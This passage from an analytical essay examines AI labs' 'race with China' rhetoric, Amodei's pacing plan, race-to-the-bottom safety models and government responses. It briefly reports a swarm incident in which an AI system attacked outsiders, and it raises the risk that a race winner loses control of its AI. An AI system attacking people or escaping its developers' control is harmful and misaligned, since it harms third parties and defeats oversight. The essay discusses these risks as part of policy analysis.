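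If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4, the chance falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution. Real races can't be measured this precisely, but close races are clearly dangerous, and a leader with a longer lead can take more care.

This supports Amodei, as does the model's result that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, which favours an agreement among American labs. But enmity matters as much as the lead. Suppose export controls raise America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but Beijing's resentment of them raises its enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The level of safety America can maintain then falls from 0.4 to 0.375, making the race slightly more dangerous despite the wider lead.

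The model also gives reason to doubt the rule that democracies can slow only by as much as they lead. When *e* is 0.5, the leader can slow by twice its lead, because the rival also fears disaster and takes some precautions of its own. The limit equals the lead only when *e* is 1, which means that the rival considers an American victory as bad as a catastrophe. By treating the lead as a strict limit, Amodei assumes something close to this about Beijing. If Chinese leaders take the dangers of AI seriously, as some analysts believe, America may be able to slow down more than he thinks.

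Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In a close race, a team that knows a rival is just behind it has more reason to skimp on safety. To avoid adding to this danger, Amodei's embedded evaluators would need to report on a lab's precautions without revealing its progress to rivals.

The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose their level of safety once and can't negotiate, that there is a single prize, and that capabilities are fixed. Sinha describes a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the damage from losing control can exceed the value of winning, and nobody is sure that the prize exists. Depending on the conditions, both sides may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the case Sinha thinks closest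 to Amodei's essay, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

According to Sinha, the laggard in this model stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. That agrees with the older model, where a rival that fears disaster as much as defeat leaves the leader more room to slow down. Sinha counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. On both models, data sharing deserved more space.

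### Could a longer lead provoke China?

Amodei's plan depends on lengthening the present lead, which is too short for what he wants. Bauschard asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy has reasons to act while it still can, by stealing models, sabotaging data centres or, in the extreme case, starting a war. Opinions differ widely on how likely a war would be. The danger would be greatest just before the lead became decisive, when America would be relying on it to buy time.

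Supporters of the buffer argument can partly answer this by arguing that a leader that uses its lead for safety work is less threatening than one that keeps it, because the lead shrinks as the work proceeds. But Beijing would have to believe this was happening. It has little reason to trust American evaluators chosen by American companies, and in May Anthropic had described a steadily widening lead as success. Washington could be more convincing if it said in advance how much of the lead it would give up and let Chinese observers check.

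Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to matter more than factories, alliances and armies, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei can reply that this is why he wants to slow down, but the question is harder to answer for people who want the lead without the slowdown.

### Washington and Beijing respond

The industry reacted more favorably than governments did. Sam Altman said that he agreed with Amodei, that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support too. Sinha points out that none of these endorsements named a rate of progress, so they committed their speakers to nothing. Altman's pledge on evaluators is the exception, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

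Donald Trump refused. According to Sinha, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and called fear of AI a "hoax". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". Sinha argues that, in the terms of the KU Leuven model, such statements set the value of winning at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement that both sides would find rational.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Their objection is sound if American labs slow down by more than their lead while Chinese labs don't slow down at all. It is much weaker against the plan Amodei described, which limits the slowdown to the size of the lead, and weaker still if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese labs would slow down too. It also depends on America controlling whatever it builds at full speed, which the Hugging Face incident gives some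 reason to doubt.

David Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI, as the two leaders, do not need anyone's permission to slow down, and that their legal liability already gives them a reason to avoid misaligned AI. His first point does not address the problem Amodei was trying to solve, which is that a lab that slows down alone loses its place. Sinha responds to the second point by arguing that the swarm attacked outsiders, not OpenAI's customers, so the market does not punish OpenAI for it, and that courts act only after the damage.

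Other critics objected to who was proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives had produced a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself. The American Conservative warned of a cartel, because established companies can bear the cost of rules that would drive out newcomers. Both objections have merit against the voluntary part of the plan. An agreement among the leading labs to slow down would preserve their ranking, which would give them an incentive to continue it after the danger had passed. If Congress set the pace instead, as Amodei would prefer, it could lift the limit once the danger ended.

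Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance. Amodei wanted to hold China back by restricting chips, but the third step of his plan invited China to negotiate.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met later in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported. The agreement is close to the sharing of incident data that Amodei had mentioned in passing, and it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

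### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay, which set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen the security around the model and improve its alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

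Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He had described the lead less precisely in his essay on a coalition of democracies. A six-week delay by every American lab would use up between an eighth and a quarter of their lead over China. Anthropic delayed alone, so it risked losing ground to OpenAI and Google instead. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

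In February Anthropic had said that it could not commit to pausing alone, and its scaling policy did not require this delay. So the delay is evidence that its leaders meant what they said about pacing. It also weakens the February argument a little, because a lab that can delay for six weeks alone could have promised at least that much.

Anthropic now also requires a 14-day wait before any newly trained model that advances the frontier can help develop later models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

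How much of the lead the rule would use up depends on how often new models arrive and how much labs rely on the latest one. If a lab trained two frontier models a year and stopped all research during each wait, it would lose four to six months of progress a year. That would use up a six-month lead in a year to eighteen months and a twelve-month lead in two to three years. In practice researchers would carry on with older models, so the loss would be much smaller. The rule would slow labs only a little as long as people and older models can do most of the work. It would slow them much more once the newest model is doing most of it, which is also when the danger is greatest and when the race with China would make an exemption most tempting.

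Besides the waiting period and the power to block unsafe models, Amodei wanted companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also opposed letting a federal law override stricter state laws.

He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise is as vague as the one in the company's 2023 statement of its views, since nobody outside Anthropic can tell what would change its mind.

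Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every country. The question is useful because anyone who would still refuse has reasons for speed besides the race with China. Amodei has given one such reason, the benefits of AI. Mowshowitz agreed that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supported the three chip bills that Amodei endorsed. But he reported that the labs had not given evaluators all the access they had promised, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

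Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Representative Greg Casar thought the plan was too weak and promoted a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. An American ban would not bind Chinese labs, so the lead over China would limit how long it could work, just as it limits Amodei's slower pace. With a six-month lead, China could reach the banned level about six months after American labs would have.

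## How the cases compare, and why the language changed

The table lists the main statements and decisions by date, with each lab's answers to the three tests. The last column covers promises a lab made or withdrew and laws it asked for.

| Case | Reason for speed | Use of the lead | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A lab must be at the cutting edge to influence AGI | None stated | To stop competing with a careful project close to AGI, and help it |
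| Anthropic, 2023 | Safety research needs large models; Amodei also mentions adversaries | Room for strict rules | To pause if safeguards are not ready |
| Altman's op-ed, July 2024 | Democracies must prevail | To spread AI's benefits | None |
| Amodei's entente strategy, October 2024 | Democracies must set the terms | Military superiority and bargaining power | None |
| Meta opens Llama to the military, November 2024 | The open standard should be American | Influence | Drops its ban on military use; its Seoul pledge stands |
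| Google's new principles, February 2025 | AI's benefits; democracies should lead | None stated | Drops its list of forbidden uses; strengthens its safety framework |
| OpenAI to the White House, March 2025 | China and economic growth | To prevail | Voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws |
| Anthropic on chips, 2025–26 | Whoever has the compute leads | Power, and unspecified "breathing room" | Gives up sales to Chinese-controlled firms; asks for mandatory tests in some documents |
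| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Time to make a model safe (lead over other companies) | To delay in two situations only |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Democracies must defend themselves | Defence, without mass surveillance at home | Two limits on use, kept at a cost |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, June 2026 | AI's benefits; competition between nations | Spare compute for testing and governing AI | Asks for mandatory tests that cannot block a release |
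| Amodei's coalition, June 2026 | Repressive states must not gain military superiority | Defence, and attracting members | Asks for a law that could block a release |
| Amodei on pacing, late 2026 | Authoritarian states must not be first; AI's benefits | Extra time for safety work | Outside evaluators, a six-week delay, a 14-day wait |

From July 2024, most of the reasons labs gave for speed involved China or authoritarian states. The main exception is Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy, in which the company withdrew most of its promise to pause and gave only safety reasons. Google and Meta mentioned competition between countries when they dropped old limits, but those limits covered only how their AI could be used. So how much a lab talks about China is a poor guide to whether it will hold back.

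### One premise, opposite advice

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, but in 2025 they drew nearly opposite conclusions from it. OpenAI wanted relief from state safety laws, while Anthropic backed California's. OpenAI also wanted more countries to be able to buy American chips without limits, but Anthropic wanted Washington to review smaller purchases too. The Next Web reports that Altman told lawmakers the government should fund safety testing without making models wait for approval, whereas Amodei later asked for a regulator that could block models.

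OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about open distribution. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first in years. Axios lists OpenAI among the companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending such models, but The Next Web reported that it was not among them. Anthropic did not sign.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to measure a lead differently. OpenAI cares more about how much of the world depends on American AI, and Anthropic about which country has the most compute and the most capable models. If an American firm sells 100,000 chips to a data centre in the Gulf, the lead grows by OpenAI's measure, because ministries and hospitals there will run on American systems. The sale adds nothing by Anthropic's measure, and the lead shrinks if Chinese labs rent the chips.

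The premise about China therefore doesn't determine any of these policies. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### What labs told different readers

A lab that chose its reasons to suit its audience would probably stress China to officials and safety to everyone else. OpenAI's record fits this pattern best. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". The Charter OpenAI published in 2018 named no country, while its March 2025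 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times. If the account of the 2017 meetings is right, OpenAI's leaders were making a national-security argument in private seven years before Altman's op-ed.

Google and Meta don't fit the pattern. Google told the public that democracies should lead in AI, then barely mentioned China to the White House. In March 2024 Meta defended open models to officials on grounds of affordability and development, and eight months later it used China as a main argument in a public post. Anthropic's arguments to the public and to officials grew closer over time. In 2023 Amodei mentioned adversaries to senators while *Core views* made its case without them, but from October 2024 he gave general readers and officials much the same argument.

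In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its publications, dated between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted 75 groups of related words by year and read the texts that mentioned ethics. The website articles used "safe" or "safety" 384 times in 2023, 687 times in 2024 and 322 times in the first seven months of 2025. At that rate the 2025 total would be about 550, a fifth below 2024 but well above 2023.

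OpenAI kept talking about safety after it started talking about China, and the word "safety" was most common in the year of the op-ed. Its meaning may have narrowed, however. By mid-2025 it appeared mostly in names for procedures, such as "safety check" and "safety testing". Raw counts also rise when a company publishes more, and they can combine different meanings of a word. "Policy", for example, peaked in 2017 because researchers use it for the rule by which a program chooses its actions.

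Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (*The People Have Spoken*, 2025) used close reading and computer analysis to study the responses to the White House's 2025 request for comments. They found that businesses broadly supported American leadership and light regulation but were "far from monolithic", while civil society groups stressed risk, trust and accountability.

That study covers a single consultation, so it can't show change over time. Wilfley and colleagues report nine terms year by year, but none concerns China or national security. Neither study can therefore show whether one reason grew as the other shrank, and judging that still depends on reading the main documents, which may not be typical of everything the labs wrote.

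### The change of administration

On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In July his administration published its AI Action Plan, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the cover carried the phrase "Winning the Race". The plan aimed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up data centre construction and get government agencies to buy more AI. According to Tech Policy Press, it also called for exporting complete packages of American AI to allies and enforcing export controls more strictly. Most of the plan resembled what OpenAI had asked for in March, though the stricter enforcement was closer to Anthropic's requests.

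If the labs were adapting to a new government, their language should have changed after the November 2024 election, most of all in papers for officials. Google's new principles, published two weeks after the inauguration, fit this explanation well. So does OpenAI's March 2025 submission, which does not mention losing control of AI. The labs' language should also have changed again when the government's position did. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking labs to give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days. The same week, OpenAI proposed mandatory testing.

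But the China argument is older than the new government. Altman's op-ed and Amodei's entente strategy both came before the election, and Meta opened Llama to the military the day before it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of their themes, covering both talk of rivalry and the idea that AI embodies a nation's values. One witness, the head of an AI company, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Transformer reports that officials around Biden privately told reporters they calculated every move to keep China from winning.

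Anthropic also defied the new administration by opposing a ban on state AI laws and refusing the Pentagon's terms. The change of government explains fairly well why some labs wrote less about the dangers of AI in early 2025, but not where the argument about China came from.

### Governments and the word "safety"

Governments were changing their vocabulary at the same time. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct that urged companies to test whether their models posed biological threats or could replicate themselves. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its plans to study bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new duty to guard American companies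 against "burdensome" foreign regulation. NATO wrote of the need to "win the technology adoption race", even if that meant accepting some risks.

Kraus considers the Trump administration the largest cause, but not the only one. In 2022, France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, so that European companies could compete in a "global race". In between, the French company Mistral became a serious AI developer, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying could kill it. France changed its position a year before Trump's election, and protecting Mistral is a more likely reason than fear of China.

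The trend partly reversed in 2026, when national security became a reason for holding back American models. Ten days after Trump promised in a June order that early access would not become compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). The national security framing therefore does not always favour speed.

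The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares American, European and Chinese policy texts, finds that Chinese policy removes the distinction between technical safety and national security. Counting English words can overstate a retreat from safety, because some work, such as testing whether models can help with biological weapons, continued under a new label.

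### China's progress

A second possibility is that the labs were responding to events in China. If so, their warnings should have grown as the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. OpenAI did cite DeepSeek's R1 in March 2025, and Kimi K3 started the dispute over open models in July 2026.

It is hard to separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of the change of government by timing, because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, immediately connected the two, saying R1 proved Trump right to cancel an order that "hamstrung" American companies. But Altman wrote his op-ed when he thought America was ahead, and his reported warning in 2017 came long before any Chinese lab was close to the frontier.

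China's progress also does not explain why the labs disagreed. All of them could see the same Chinese models, but they variously asked for fewer rules, fewer chip sales or more open models. It does not explain why OpenAI's Altman and Lehane became more willing in 2026 to include China in a global body, while Chinese models remained close behind. One could argue that a stronger rival is a more necessary partner, but then China's progress supports both racing and negotiating.

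### Contracts, rules and elections

If commercial interest drove the change, each lab's proposals should match its business, and labs should use the China argument where money or regulation is at stake. Technology companies were already using the argument this way well before 2024. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about privacy, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Palantir and the data company Scale AI used the threat from China to argue for a larger military AI budget, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

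The argument later became a standard one against AI laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website aimed at Californians, with the message that the safety bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that differing state laws would help China. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, as did Altman personally.

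Transformer, the publication that collected most of these examples, based its article on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and three colleagues, one of whom is Transformer's editor. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which the article discloses. The article also criticises the funder's circle.

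The public record contains little evidence from industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the sources cited in public comments on AI rules. Business commenters cited significantly less evidence of every type than most other groups and relied mainly on websites. The study notes that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, so companies may not need well-documented comments to get their way.

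The labs' proposals closely match their interests, from OpenAI's request for infrastructure to Anthropic's request for chip controls. But self-interest alone can't explain why the language changed in 2024, because the labs already wanted money and light regulation before then. The safety-first rationale was also useful to them, since it helped recruit researchers worried about AI's risks. The language changed because the labs needed more from governments. By 2024 OpenAI wanted power stations and permits on a national scale, and within two years the Pentagon was buying AI from every large lab. National security is a more natural argument for those requests than safety.

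Commercial interest is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's decisions to give up sales in China and at the Pentagon. Its support for SB 53 does not look like an attempt to burden smaller rivals either, since the law exempted most of them.

### Changed minds

The labs' leaders may also have come to believe what they were saying. As AI improved, the question of who controls it became more urgent, and a person who fears a badly made superintelligence has good reason to fear one in the hands of a dictator. Some people in Washington raised both fears. According to Transformer, officials in the Biden administration came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Bostrom had analysed that last possibility in *Superintelligence*, where he called it a decisive strategic advantage.

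Some people moved from one subject to the other. WIRED traced the 2022 chip controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute. Another member, Tarun Chhabra, later testified for Anthropic in favour of tighter controls. For this group, withholding chips from China was probably a way to act on their worries about AI, not a replacement for them.

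People who sincerely hold a belief should express much the same view to different audiences, change it when the evidence changes, and keep it even at some disadvantage to themselves. Amodei's statements come closest to meeting these tests. He made a version of the China argument to senators under Biden, to general readers in 2024 and to the Trump administration in 2025. He gave up military business to keep his limits, and he called for pacing after the Hugging Face attack even though Trump opposed it. However, his views on chips have always suited his company.

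Altman's record is harder to interpret this way. He reportedly warned officials about China in 2017, praised cooperation in Beijing in 2023, saw no third option in 2024 and endorsed pacing in 2026. The first three positions suited his audiences, but the last did not suit Trump, so it is better evidence of what Altman thinks. But pacing was also popular among his staff. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition asking Washington to support international tools for slowing AI development, and Altman said that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape it.

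The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, calls Anthropic's position incoherent because a global slowdown needs the cooperation of the country Anthropic wants to deny chips. During the Cold War, governments sought cooperation from rivals while denying them technology, though the two policies can interfere with each other.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Scholars worried about this language before the labs adopted it. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and encourages people to cut corners. In *AGI*, a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh described many separate competitions, over researchers, business and military uses, and acknowledged that competition can drive innovation.

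By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached a stronger conclusion, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because almost everyone who tells it in its strong form is a Westerner. He argued that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. This is consistent with Anthropic's scaling policy, which discusses only rival companies. But "fiction" is too strong if it implies that a Chinese lead is impossible, since Chinese labs are only months behind whether or not Beijing is trying to win.

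Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for argument's sake that the countries are competing and asks whether dropping safety rules would help. It would help only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Such a short lead is a weak reason to give up lasting protections. But someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI wins permanently would reply that even a month's lead matters.

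Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue mainly against that belief in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that America might lose the race, that the race might start a war, and that the winner might lose control of what it built. They don't think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first, and fear that American policy could change that. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

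A little evidence suggests that the rhetoric has effects in China. Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference when the AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant told her colleagues that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and the two governments still agreed to a regular dialogue a year later.
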